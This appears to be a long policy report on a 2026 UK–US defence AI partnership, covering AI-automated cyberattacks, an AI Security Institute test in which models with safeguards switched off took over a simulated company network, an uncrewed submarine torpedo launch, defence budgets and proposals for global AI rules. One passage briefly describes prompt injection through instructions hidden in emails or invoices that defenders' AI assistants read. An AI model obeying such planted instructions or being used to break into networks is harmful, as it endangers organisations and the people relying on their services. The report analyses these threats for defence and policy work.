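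The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), in which "super intelligence" means AI. The FBI warned of campaigns since at least October against organisations in "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement", and described Artex as one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks.

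The notice is weak evidence of attacks on power stations, although it sounds like a warning about them. Its only named examples are government and law enforcement, and the FBI did not identify any victims or culprits. The technical details mostly concern office systems. The attackers were guessing passwords, probing Microsoft login services and collecting information about Oracle's human resources software. The details don't mention any attack on the equipment that opens valves or switches power.

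An attack on office computers can stop a physical service. In 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution.

In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC separately forecast that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. CISA, however, reported that such attacks had already reached infrastructure organisations in the United States. The two statements are compatible if the NCSC meant attacks that cut off supplies and CISA was counting any break-in.

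### What they told organisations to do

The agencies mostly repeated old advice with more urgency. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly every attack it had seen. CISA told organisations to take systems off the internet where they could, install security updates promptly, and divide their networks so that one break-in would not expose everything.

FBI officials gave more thought to how automation changes attacks. An AI agent can chain several minor mistakes together. For example, it might find a password stored on a forgotten test website, then discover that the password belongs to an account with too many privileges. A security team that fixes the most severe flaws first might leave all three mistakes until last. The FBI therefore wants organisations to start with the flaws that could lead an attacker to an important system.

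It also wants them to contain attacks automatically, for example by cancelling a stolen password or cutting off an infected computer before a person has looked at the case. CISA was more cautious and asked organisations to name people who can take "preapproved and tested" steps. Automatic systems will make mistakes because many alerts will be false, as with ships. Wrongly cancelling an employee's password wastes ten minutes, but wrongly cutting off the computer that controls a pump could interrupt the water supply. It would make sense to automate password cancellations and let an operator decide whether to cut off a computer like that.

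Attackers can get in through the defenders' own AI tools by hiding instructions in an email or invoice that an AI assistant will read. The FBI says tools that read outside material should not be able to make payments or change settings without a person's approval.

### Results from a British test

On 1 December the NCSC published a second warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after a test by the government's AI Security Institute. The institute had built a simulated network, Zero Energy, with the NCSC's help. Despite its name, it represents the office network of a fictional research company, not a power station.

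The institute followed many good security practices and did not plant a flaw for the models to find. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a report by the news desk of the IT company KBY Technologies, gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all twelve attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all eleven attempts that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The median cost of a successful attack was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

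A real attack would be harder in some ways. Nobody was monitoring the test network or trying to remove the models, and a configuration error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the public from using these models to hack. But the network had no deliberately built way in, and the best models got through every time for less than the price of a day's consultancy. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, and expects freely downloadable models to reach a similar level during 2027.

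### How the two countries share warnings

The alerts show how quickly the agencies already share public information. The FBI published technical details of Artex on 13 November. CISA's alert on 30 November linked to the FBI's alert and to the NCSC's warning from the previous week, and credited Canada's cyber agency as a contributor. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) noted similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany at about the same time. In June, the Five Eyes countries had jointly warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months.

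Some of the information the agencies share is ready to use. The FBI's December notice lists 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks, and a British company can check its records for them the same day. Such lists go out of date quickly because cloud companies reassign addresses to innocent customers (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Agencies also exchange secret material, including intelligence about who is behind an attack, but the public cannot judge how well that works.

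If Taskforce RAID and the CDAO took up cyber defence, joint software for finding security flaws might be useful, but another route for the same warnings would add little to these channels.

### AI on the defenders' side

AI already helps defenders most by finding flaws in software. A model can search a program's code for mistakes, write a test that shows whether an attacker could use one, and draft a repair. Engineers then check that the repair does not break anything else. Horne said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month.

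AI can also rank security alerts. A large company's security software may produce thousands a day, most of them about harmless events such as an employee logging in from a hotel. A model can group the alerts about the same account and put the group that most resembles a break-in at the top.

The third use is speeding up repairs, which has its own risks. Johnson reported that installing fixes for AI-found flaws en masse appeared to have caused part of a series of American outages in November. Officials attributed most of the outages to technical problems rather than attackers, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

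In July the NCSC set out plans for a national "Cyber Shield". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes it as a defence run with AI agents. Futurescot reported that "red" agents would search for weaknesses and "blue" agents would detect and contain break-ins. The shield is still a plan, but it is much closer to protecting infrastructure from hackers than anything in the partnership.

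David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes. A hacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to another target, but a defender's agent that crashes a server disrupts the system it is meant to protect.

### Why old control equipment is slow to fix

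Much of the machinery in infrastructure depends on small industrial computers that read sensors and operate valves, pumps or circuit breakers. Owners often keep them for 20 years or more. Many older models run any command they receive without requiring a password, because the designers assumed that nobody outside the building could send commands.

Updating a computer that controls industrial equipment usually means restarting it, which may require stopping the plant. The manufacturer and the owner have to test the update first, since an error could damage equipment or hurt someone. If a plant stops for maintenance once a year, a fix that arrives on a random day will wait six months on average. Sometimes there is no fix because the manufacturer has closed or no longer supports the product.

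In December, the NCSC advised owners to install fixes "within hours (rather than days)" on systems connected to the internet. Few owners could do that with industrial controllers, so their best protection is to keep the controllers off the internet. A one-way link can send readings to the office without letting commands back in. AI can find old controllers and watch for odd commands, but owners still have to wait for the next plant shutdown to install fixes.

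### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, and MPs approved it in principle in January 2026. It would strengthen the 2018 regulations, which cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Ministers must make further regulations before many of the new duties can start, so the 2018 rules were probably still the main ones in force during the autumn attacks. Amendments may have changed some of the details below.

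As introduced, the bill would extend regulation to data centres and roughly a thousand companies that manage other organisations' IT. A hacker who breaks into one of these IT companies may reach all its customers. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, such as a company that provides chemicals to a water treatment works.

Organisations under the new rules would have to manage their security risks and report serious incidents faster, sending their regulator a first report within 24 hours and a full one within 72, with copies to the NCSC. They would also have to report incidents that could have caused serious disruption but did not. The most serious breaches of the rules could bring fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

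The bill would not cover supermarkets, although food is a critical sector and a cyber attack in 2025 cost Marks & Spencer about £300 million in profit by the company's own estimate. Companies would also not have to report attacks to the Ministry of Defence. If Taskforce RAID wanted records of real attacks on British infrastructure to train or test its software, it would have to ask the NCSC or the companies for them.

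## The torpedo fired from a British undersea drone

On 13 September 2026 a British uncrewed submarine called Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo at a naval test range in north-west Scotland. The torpedo was an exercise version with no warhead. Downing Street made the launch public nine days later, calling it a "historic live firing" in the press release that announced the AI partnership.

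The US Navy described the test more modestly, as a proof-of-concept launch meant to prove the interfaces between the torpedo and the vehicle (Allison, 2026, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*). The two descriptions are compatible, since "live firing" can simply mean that a real torpedo left a real vehicle at sea. But the American wording is the better guide to what happened, because many readers would take "live firing" to mean there was an explosion.

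### Excalibur

MSubs, a small company in Plymouth, built Excalibur under a £15.4 million contract that the Ministry of Defence announced in December 2022. According to Scott's *UK awards contract for Cetus extra-large AUV*, the vehicle runs on batteries and was designed for a range of up to 1,000 miles. When the Royal Navy (2025) named the vehicle, it gave a length of 12 metres, a width of two metres and a displacement of 19 tonnes, though Baird Maritime's *XV Excalibur* lists 25 tonnes. MSubs can double the space for payloads by inserting another section of hull. Extra batteries would extend the range but leave less room for anything else.

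The ministry wanted Excalibur by the end of 2024. MSubs launched it in February 2025 and the navy formally took it over that December, according to *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing*, a government news story. The vehicle went through two trials before the handover. In summer 2025, staff in Australia controlled it in British waters from more than 10,000 miles away. It then went to sea with a quantum clock made by Infleqtion, which the Royal Navy (2025) called the first such device to operate in an underwater vessel. Satellite signals do not reach a submerged vehicle, so its software has to estimate its position from speed, direction and elapsed time. Small errors in each add up over a long trip, and a better clock reduces only the error in elapsed time.

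In June 2026 the Submarine Delivery Agency, which buys the navy's submarines, gave MSubs another £6.7 million for trials lasting until May 2028. One aim was to test payloads on Excalibur to show what it could do for the military. The agency did not invite other bidders because it thought only MSubs knew the vehicle well enough to operate it safely, according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain funding more trials on large drone submarine*.

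The navy has said since the naming ceremony that Excalibur "will not perform operational duties". The September launch was valuable for what the two navies learned for later vehicles, since it added no weapon to the fleet.

### The Mk 48

The Royal Navy's drone fired a Mk 48, the standard heavyweight torpedo of American and Australian submarines, which use it against ships and other submarines. It weighs about 1.7 tonnes, according to Szondy (2026), in *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch*. British submarines carry a different torpedo, Spearfish.

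Published accounts disagree about which version of the torpedo was fired. *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026) reports that the website Navy Lookout identified it as a Mod 7, a recent model with an improved sonar known as CBASS. Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* calls it a Mod 4, a much older model.

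This affects Downing Street's claim that the United States and Australia developed the torpedo jointly. A US Navy budget document describes the joint project as work on the CBASS version. The original Mk 48 was an American design. Downing Street's description is therefore fair if Excalibur fired a Mod 7, but not if it fired a Mod 4.

### Joining the torpedo to the vehicle

Officials said the test proved the mechanical, electrical and software integration of the torpedo with the drone, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). They have published few engineering details, but the main problems are easy to infer from how a crewed submarine fires a torpedo.

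Excalibur carried its torpedo underneath, according to *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel* (Udinmwen, 2026). Crewed submarines instead keep their torpedoes inside the hull and push them out through a tube. A Mk 48 is nearly six metres long, about half the length of Excalibur, so carrying one underneath adds drag and makes the vehicle harder to steer. The mounting has to hold the torpedo firmly in a current and then release it without letting it hit the hull or propeller.

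The launch also upsets the vehicle's balance. A torpedo of that size displaces roughly 1.3 tonnes of seawater, 0.4 tonnes less than its own weight. When the torpedo leaves, Excalibur is 0.4 tonnes too light and will start to rise unless it takes in water or steers down. The crew of a large nuclear submarine would barely notice a change of that size.

The electrical connection has to supply power and data until launch, keep seawater out, and then break without damaging either side. It must never send a stray signal that starts the torpedo early.

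The software has to give the torpedo its settings, such as its depth, its course, and how far it should travel before searching for a target. That last setting helps stop it from homing in on the vessel that fired it. On an American submarine, these settings come from the combat control system, the computers the crew use to track targets and prepare weapons. The torpedo's software has to be compatible with this system. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, notes that one software version for the Mod 7 works only with a particular version of the control system or a later one.

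Excalibur has no control room, so engineers fitted what Shephard calls a "specialist management system to fire and control" the torpedo. The system may imitate the messages a submarine would send, or the torpedo may have used simpler software. A submarine crew can steer a Mk 48 after launch through a thin wire that unwinds behind it. The word "control" might mean that Excalibur could do this too, but it could equally refer to preparing the torpedo before launch.

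### Project Broadsword

The Americans called the work Project Broadsword. Rafidiarimanda reports that the US Department of the Navy's Rapid Capabilities Office approved it in February 2026. Other participants included the Royal Navy, the US Navy's torpedo engineers at Keyport in Washington state, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military. The launch was also called Trial Iron, which seems to be the British name.

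The project took about seven months from approval to launch, ending with a three-week experiment in Scotland. That is fast for AUKUS Pillar 2. But Broadsword had a much easier task because the vehicle and the torpedo already existed. A single launch from an experimental vehicle on a closed range also needs far less safety work than a weapon that sailors will live with and carry around the world.

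Rafidiarimanda describes the launch as a milestone for Pillar 2's signature project on payloads for underwater drones. Broadsword covers the same subject, but the US Navy approved it three months before the defence ministers announced the project. The announcement therefore cannot have prompted the torpedo work, although the ministers may well have had that work in mind.

### Target, firing order and AI

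An attack by a submarine involves several steps before and after the launch itself, and the public accounts cover only some of them.

| Step in an attack | What the public accounts establish |
|---|---|
| Carrying the torpedo under water | Done |
| Supplying it with power and settings | Done, according to officials |
| Launching it | Done |
| Finding and identifying a target | No target reported |
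| Getting permission to fire | Method not disclosed |
| Guiding the torpedo to the target | Not reported |
| Damaging the target | Not tested, since there was no warhead |

Neither Downing Street nor press accounts of the American statement mentioned a target. The torpedo could have had one even without a warhead, because navies regularly fire exercise torpedoes at real submarines and record how close they get. But if Excalibur had found a target and the torpedo had reached it, the two governments would probably have said so, because that would have been a far bigger achievement than the launch.

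Britain carried out a fuller torpedo test in 2024. Over three days off Scotland, a Vanguard-class submarine fired the latest Spearfish at targets on the surface and under water, according to the Royal Navy (2024). The crew also practised with the weapon. The trial was meant to confirm that a finished torpedo worked on a submarine in service, a much higher standard than Broadsword needed to meet.

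Neither government has explained who gave the order to fire or how it reached the vehicle. Test range staff normally check that the water is clear before a torpedo launch, so a person very likely approved the shot. They could have sent the order through a cable or as a coded sound through the water. Engineers could also have programmed the vehicle in advance to fire at a set time and place. In that case, a person would have decided to fire, but people might have been unable to stop the launch once Excalibur had dived.

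It is also unclear whether AI played any part. Baird Maritime lists MarineAI's autonomy software among Excalibur's equipment, and this software may have steered the vehicle to the launch point. The launch itself does not require AI, because a short program could check the depth and speed, confirm that the torpedo is ready, and open the release. Downing Street announced the firing under a headline about AI but did not say that AI had aimed or launched the torpedo.

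### Whether it was a first

Downing Street said that neither country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before. Trevithick (2026) repeated the claim in the headline *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K.* The claim is probably true, since it comes from the two governments that would know, but it depends on how "undersea" and "vessel" are defined.

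In the 1960s, the US Navy had drone helicopters that could drop torpedoes. From 1979 it had CAPTOR, a mine moored in deep water that released a torpedo when its sensors detected a submarine, without a human order for each shot. Few people would call CAPTOR a vessel, because it could not move, and its torpedo weighed a fraction of what a Mk 48 does.

The two navies had already fired an American weapon from a British uncrewed vessel in 2021, when they launched a Switchblade 300, a small guided missile, from an experimental boat called MADFOX during a NATO exercise off Portugal. That test was part of a joint programme named "Interoperability to Interchangeability", according to Scott, in *Switchblade 300 fired from USV as part of US/UK sensor-to-shooter demo*. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said the Excalibur launch "validates our shared vision for true interchangeability", an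 aim that dates back to at least 2021.

Rafidiarimanda points out that Ukraine has already used armed uncrewed vehicles in combat against the Russian fleet, including an underwater drone called Sub Sea Baby that attacked a submarine in the Black Sea. That drone appears to have carried its explosive to the target and blown up with it, whereas Excalibur can launch a torpedo from a distance and return. The British and American claim therefore still holds, although Excalibur has only been used on a test range.

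### What an armed uncrewed submarine would be for

Trevithick thinks uncrewed submarines that can attack other vessels could make new tactics possible and fill gaps where a navy has no crewed submarine to send. Filling those gaps matters a good deal to Britain, which has only a handful of attack submarines and has struggled to keep them available.

The obvious attraction of an armed drone is its lower cost. An Astute-class attack submarine costs well over £1 billion, more than 60 times the price of Excalibur's original contract. That comparison makes the drone look better value than it is, because an Astute can carry dozens of weapons, cross an ocean at speed and stay at sea for months, and its crew can deal with situations that nobody planned for. A useful armed drone would also need better sensors than a test vehicle, and a new Mk 48 torpedo costs several million dollars. Even so, a navy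 can send a drone to places where it would not risk the lives of a hundred sailors.

Such a drone would mostly have to wait for its targets, because its batteries would drain too quickly in a chase and a nuclear submarine could outrun it. Doubling a vehicle's speed through water takes about eight times the power but halves the travel time, so each mile uses about four times the energy. A vehicle that could travel 1,000 miles at its most economical speed would travel only about 250 at double that speed.

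The range also limits where the drone can wait. If the patrol area is 400 miles from port, the round trip uses 800 of the 1,000 miles, leaving only 200 for patrolling. A torpedo hanging underneath would reduce that further.

In a narrow passage, the drones can wait for enemy submarines to come to them. Suppose each drone could detect and reach a submarine up to 10 miles away. Ten drones, spaced 20 miles apart, could then cover a 200-mile line. If each spent a third of its time on patrol and the rest travelling, charging or under repair, the navy would need thirty to keep ten in place. These figures are invented, and a quiet submarine might pass much closer without being heard, but they show why the idea makes sense only if the drones are cheap and numerous.

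This would be a little like a minefield that the navy could move or bring home. It fits Atlantic Bastion, the plan for watching the North Atlantic. Army Recognition's *British Navy takes delivery of XV Excalibur autonomous submarine* describes the plan as a mixture of surveillance, deterrence and sea denial (making an area too dangerous for an enemy to use). A Russian captain who knew that some drones in a passage carried torpedoes would have to move more carefully or take another route, even if most carried only microphones.

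An armed drone would do much less against the sabotage that has worried governments around the Baltic. A torpedo built to sink ships is useless for warning a merchant crew dragging an anchor, and sinking their ship in peacetime would be indefensible. Cable owners would benefit more from a drone that can inspect the seabed and record who was there than from an armed one.

### Giving orders under water

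Communication is probably the hardest problem for an armed drone. A surfaced vehicle can use satellites, but a deeply submerged one is out of ordinary radio contact. Very low radio frequencies reach a little way down, but they need huge transmitters on land and carry only short messages in one direction. Sound travels much further, but a coded signal takes around ten seconds to cover 15 kilometres and carries little data, and an enemy may hear it. The drone could also send up a buoy or come near the surface, but an aircraft might then spot it.

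The 2025 trial with Australia made some progress here. The Royal Navy (2025) said it had communicated with Excalibur from the other side of the world while the vehicle was submerged. Satellites and cables on land can carry a signal most of the way from Australia to Britain, so the difficult part is the last stretch through the water. That part is much easier in a peacetime exercise, when the operators know where the vehicle is and can place a relay nearby. In a war, an enemy might attack the relay first.

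Suppose a hostile submarine is crossing a drone's 20-mile strip at 10 knots, and the drone detects it halfway across. The drone then has an hour to come up, send a recording, wait for an officer to decide, go back down and find the submarine again. If the officer is busy or wants a second opinion, the target will be gone. The navy could avoid this delay by letting the software decide instead, but that would change human control of weapons as well as solve an engineering problem.

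An armed drone could also mistake a friendly submarine for a Russian one. British, American and other allied submarines use the same waters as Russian ones and try just as hard to stay quiet. Navies avoid firing on friendly submarines partly by keeping track of where they are allowed to go, and an armed drone would need some of that information on board. The information and the American torpedo would make the drone valuable to capture, and a slow vehicle with no crew is easier to capture than a warship.

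Armed drones could still be useful. Operators could restrict them to wartime and to areas that friendly submarines have left, much as navies do with mines. That would remove much of the risk of attacking the wrong submarine, but it would also limit what the drones could do.

### Larger vehicles and the next trials

The Royal Navy wants to become a "hybrid navy" that uses uncrewed vessels where possible and crewed ones where necessary. It has begun to arm the uncrewed part of this force. In a trial reported in July 2026, it launched a one-way attack drone from one of its vessels for the first time, and it plans to extend that ability across the fleet, including the aircraft carriers, according to The Aviationist's *Royal Navy Trials First At-Sea Strike Drone Launch* (2026).

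The ministry has always treated Excalibur as a step towards a vehicle for real operations, which would work alone or alongside crewed submarines. The likely successor is the Type 93, an uncrewed submarine planned for a later phase of Atlantic Bastion, but it is unclear whether it will carry torpedoes. Shephard sees the September launch as a sign that allied navies are moving from surveillance towards attack, though in its headline it says only that the test "raises questions" about what those navies will require. Weapons are one of several options, as the Submarine Delivery Agency plans to hold competitions for other payloads in the coming years.

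A smaller type of drone will reach the fleet first. Project Scylla lets an Astute-class submarine launch and recover a drone through a torpedo tube. The navy tested this from HMS *Astute* in May 2025 and has since completed a second successful trial, according to Naval News' *UK Royal Navy Completes 2nd Trial of SSN UUV Launch-and-Recovery Capability Development*. The ministry aims to have a first version in service during the 2026–27 financial year, according to Scott's *UK sets IOC goal for submarine AUV launch and recovery capability*. These drones are for spying and seabed work. Short range matters less because a crewed submarine carries them most of the way.

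Naval Today reports that the next torpedo project, CUTLASS, will use the Dive-XL, made by the American company Anduril, to study how to command such a vehicle and use it in a fight. Broadsword mostly left those questions open. *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Navy had already picked Anduril in March 2026 to develop an extra-large underwater vessel, after the longest demonstration yet by a vehicle of that type. Australia has gone furthest in buying, with up to A$1.7 billion for a fleet of Anduril's Ghost Sharks.

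Britain therefore supplied the vehicle for the first launch, but the Americans and Australians are using a different manufacturer for the vehicles they are developing and buying. MSubs may still benefit if the Royal Navy orders something larger based on Excalibur. In their statement, the Americans promised follow-on work with "international partners", which could include British engineers working on CUTLASS, but they did not specify a British role.

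### How the launch relates to the partnership

The Prime Minister's Office used the launch to support the case for the new partnership. In the press release, Burnham goes straight from discussing the partnership to claiming that joint British and American work "already shows what can be achieved".

The launch is good evidence that the two navies can work together on hardware. British engineers had to receive enough information about an American torpedo to connect it to a vehicle from a small company in Plymouth, and seven months was enough to get permission and do the work. Taskforce RAID and the CDAO will face similar rules on sharing secrets and exporting technology. It would help them to know whether Broadsword relied on the AUKUS exemption from export licences or a separate arrangement between the governments, but neither government has published this.

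The firing is much weaker evidence about the partnership's own work. Neither office appears in Rafidiarimanda's list of the bodies behind Broadsword, and Taskforce RAID did not exist when the US Navy approved the project. Connecting a torpedo to a drone is also a different task from training software to spot threats to a pipeline. Engineers can see at once whether the torpedo has left the vehicle, but they may need months of records to learn how many threats a detection program missed.

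Exercise Lanternfish, another AUKUS event that summer, was closer to what Downing Street says the partnership is for. The British, American and Australian navies spent six weeks practising the protection of undersea infrastructure in two American states and off south-western Australia. British divers operated a small remote-controlled submersible that finds mines and other explosives, according to the Royal Navy (2026), and a survey team launched an autonomous underwater vehicle. Rafidiarimanda reports that the three navies concentrated on linking their vehicles and sensors into one surveillance network. Downing Street did not mention the exercise when it announced the partnership.

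## How the partnership fits British defence and AI policy

The partnership continues a policy Keir Starmer's government set in 2025 to get AI and uncrewed machines into the British forces quickly and share some of the work with allies. Andy Burnham inherited that policy and its budget. He has added an AI unit at the centre of government and a campaign for worldwide AI standards. The campaign is hard to reconcile with Donald Trump's views on AI.

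### What the Strategic Defence Review recommended

The government published the Strategic Defence Review on 2 June 2025 and accepted all 62 of its recommendations. Three outsiders led the review: Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary general; General Sir Richard Barrons; and Fiona Hill, who had advised Trump on Russia during his first term.

According to the House of Lords Library, the reviewers argued that parts of the armed forces had been "hollowed out". They wanted the army, navy and air force each to use a mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment. They suggested that the army should get about 20% of its fighting strength from crewed vehicles such as tanks, 40% from reusable drones, and 40% from shells, missiles and single-use drones.

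The 2025 Strategic Defence Review made the shift towards AI and autonomy an immediate priority. Its recommendations included the Digital Targeting Web, a centre to set common standards for uncrewed systems, and a protected fund for AI. It also recommended that the Ministry of Defence spend at least 10% of its equipment budget on new technology each year, and that the Royal Navy take a leading role in coordinating the protection of undersea cables and pipelines.

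The AI fund is the partnership's most direct precursor. The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) describes Taskforce RAID as the "AI investment fund". The British half of the partnership therefore grew out of a recommendation made 15 months earlier, and Burnham did not have to set up a new body before making a deal with the US.

### What the Defence Investment Plan pays for

The plan sets a budget for carrying out the review. It came out after Taskforce RAID launched in June 2026. The Ministry of Defence notes on its website that the plan was published under Starmer's government, which ended on 20 July.

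In 2025 the government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems in *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. Rozouvan reports in *UK to invest GBP5 billion for autonomous systems and directed energy weapons* that more than £2 billion of that was new money. The 2026 plan's figure is "over £5bn" over four years, or about £1 in every £60 of planned defence spending. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the two totals cover different years and ministers did not separate new money from old in the 2026 total.

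Nearly half of the £5 billion will go on two naval programmes. The government has set aside at least £1.3 billion for a fleet of crewed and uncrewed vessels, and £1.1 billion for autonomous minehunting equipment it is buying jointly with France. The army will get £400 million for cheap, expendable drones and weapons, and the air force £300 million to start developing uncrewed jets that fly alongside its fighters. The item closest to the partnership's stated purpose is £230 million for autonomous seabed systems to protect critical national infrastructure.

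The plan sets aside £300 million specifically for AI, about 0.1% of the £298 billion total. Taskforce RAID gets £100 million, as does Project FRONTIER, which develops software to help commanders and officials make decisions. Another £80 million will pay for AI tools for army commanders, and £20 million for AI that sorts underwater surveillance data. These figures understate the military's spending on AI because most of it is inside larger programmes such as the Digital Targeting Web.

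Several lines could support joint work with the Americans on protecting infrastructure:

| Budget line | Sum over four years | Possible use in the partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID | £100 million | Staff and contracts for joint software |
| AI for underwater surveillance | £20 million | Sorting sonar recordings |
| Project FRONTIER and related work | £100 million | Computing power and planning tools |
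| Protection of underwater infrastructure | £330 million | Sensors and ships that collect data |
| Short-range counter-drone equipment | Over £750 million | Guarding bases and other sites |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion | Passing alerts between units |
| AUKUS Pillar 2 payloads | No figure given | Sensors for underwater drones |

The £330 million includes upgrades to RFA *Proteus*, the ship Britain uses to survey and protect the seabed. That total is more than 16 times the sum for underwater AI, which seems a reasonable balance because someone has to make the recordings before software can analyse them.

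None of this money is for the partnership. Ministers published the plan at least two months before Burnham announced the partnership, and they did not mention it in the AI chapter or the list of international projects. That list includes American work on AI and autonomy only through AUKUS. Burnham added no money for the partnership when he announced it.

Taskforce RAID is the obvious source of funds, but it has little to spare. Its £100 million works out at £25 million a year, or about £6 million for each of its four projects. It plans to deliver results in "sprints" of six to nine months. A joint program using public ship-tracking data might fit into one sprint, but a network of new sensors would cost far too much.

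A bigger joint project would also have to satisfy a new government spending rule. The ministry can now start work on new equipment only once its most senior civil servant judges the project affordable and deliverable. Ministers introduced the rule because their predecessors had announced many projects without enough money to pay for them. It should also prevent unfunded commitments under the partnership, which has no budget.

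The ministry must also report to Parliament every year on how it is carrying out the plan, with the first report due by July 2027. If the partnership has received money by then, that report would be a natural place to disclose it.

### The prime minister's AI Taskforce

Burnham launched a civilian AI Taskforce on 24 July 2026, four days after taking office. Its job is to direct the government's AI strategy, improve public services and help the economy grow, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). It has no formal connection with Taskforce RAID.

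Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic, chairs the AI Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and attends Cabinet. Burnham modelled it on the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020, which showed how much a small unit could do with the prime minister's backing. But that unit had one urgent goal and a large budget, while the AI Taskforce has to cover areas ranging from hospital paperwork to industrial policy.

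The AI Security Institute is the clearest link between the military work and Burnham's civilian policy. It works with Taskforce RAID, and Burnham has moved it from the technology department to the new office that combines Downing Street and the Cabinet Office, so its findings should now reach the prime minister more quickly. The Cabinet Office did not give the AI Taskforce, which was part of the same reorganisation, a role in defence.

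### The National Centre for Information Defence

The National Centre for Information Defence, which Burnham announced in the same UN speech as the partnership, deals with disinformation rather than physical attacks such as cable sabotage. Burnham said the Kremlin spends about £1.3 billion a year on manipulating information and that Russian agencies had forged the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC. He warned that AI would "multiply the threat".

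False alarms will be a problem here too, because the centre's staff will have to find a few hostile accounts among millions of ordinary ones and then show that a foreign government controls them. Wrongly labelling a British citizen's opinions as Russian propaganda would harm free speech. Burnham did not explain how the centre would avoid this.

Burnham announced the centre in the same speech as the partnership with the United States, but Washington would be an unlikely partner for it because the two governments have moved in opposite directions on countering disinformation. In April 2025 the Trump administration closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, which it accused of censoring Americans. Burnham offered British help to other countries instead, citing Britain's support for Moldova in protecting its elections.

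### Two speeches about global rules

The same split was clearer on AI regulation. Trump addressed the General Assembly on the morning of 22 September, and *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026) had reported the speech by 11.34 a.m. New York time. Burnham spoke that evening, but his plan was not a response to Trump's speech, because *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) had described it several hours before Trump spoke.

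Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He wanted to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", while the Department of Justice watched it closely. He also compared AI safety warnings to climate change warnings, which he has long dismissed (RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026)).

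Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. He wanted governments to have enough information about these models, and enough access to them, to prepare for the risks. He said elected governments should make the fundamental decisions and that AI was "too important to be left to chance". Britain would pursue an agreement through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

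The public statements leave some room for compromise, because principles and standards can be voluntary and Trump objected to a scheme of control. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). His warning about where discussion might lead suggests that he did not oppose all discussion.

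The main difficulty is access to AI models. Most of the leading ones are American, so British demands to see more of them fall mainly on American businesses. Hits Radio reports that British officials have told AI developers they expect full visibility over new models and have threatened to legislate if they don't get it. Even if Burnham calls this transparency, Trump may regard it as foreign control of American technology.

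### The Manchester Compact

By the end of November, Burnham's idea was called the Manchester Compact, after the city that will host the G20 summit. Under the proposal, people would have to be able to intervene in what advanced AI does, developers would report serious incidents, and independent bodies would check that models were safe (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). Burnham warned that AI could outpace human oversight (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026)).

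Incident reporting looks like the easiest of these for Washington to accept. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents, so the Trump administration has already accepted something similar with its main rival. Independent safety checks would be much harder, because they would let someone outside the company, and perhaps outside the country, find fault with an American product before its release.

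The government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks fail, Britain will have lost a year in which it could have legislated, although the threat of a British law may give Burnham leverage.

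G20 leaders normally decide by consensus, so the United States could block the compact. The other members could still proceed without it, as they did in November 2025, when Trump boycotted the Johannesburg summit and they adopted a declaration without American support. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on one in Politico, refers to a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. A coalition would be easier to achieve than a G20 consensus, but without the United States it would exclude the government with the most power over the leading developers.

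### Can a close American ally be an "honest broker"?

Burnham wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" between countries with different views on AI. He based the offer on Britain's position as "America's closest ally", its ties with the European Union, its seat on the Security Council and its work with China, India and Brazil.

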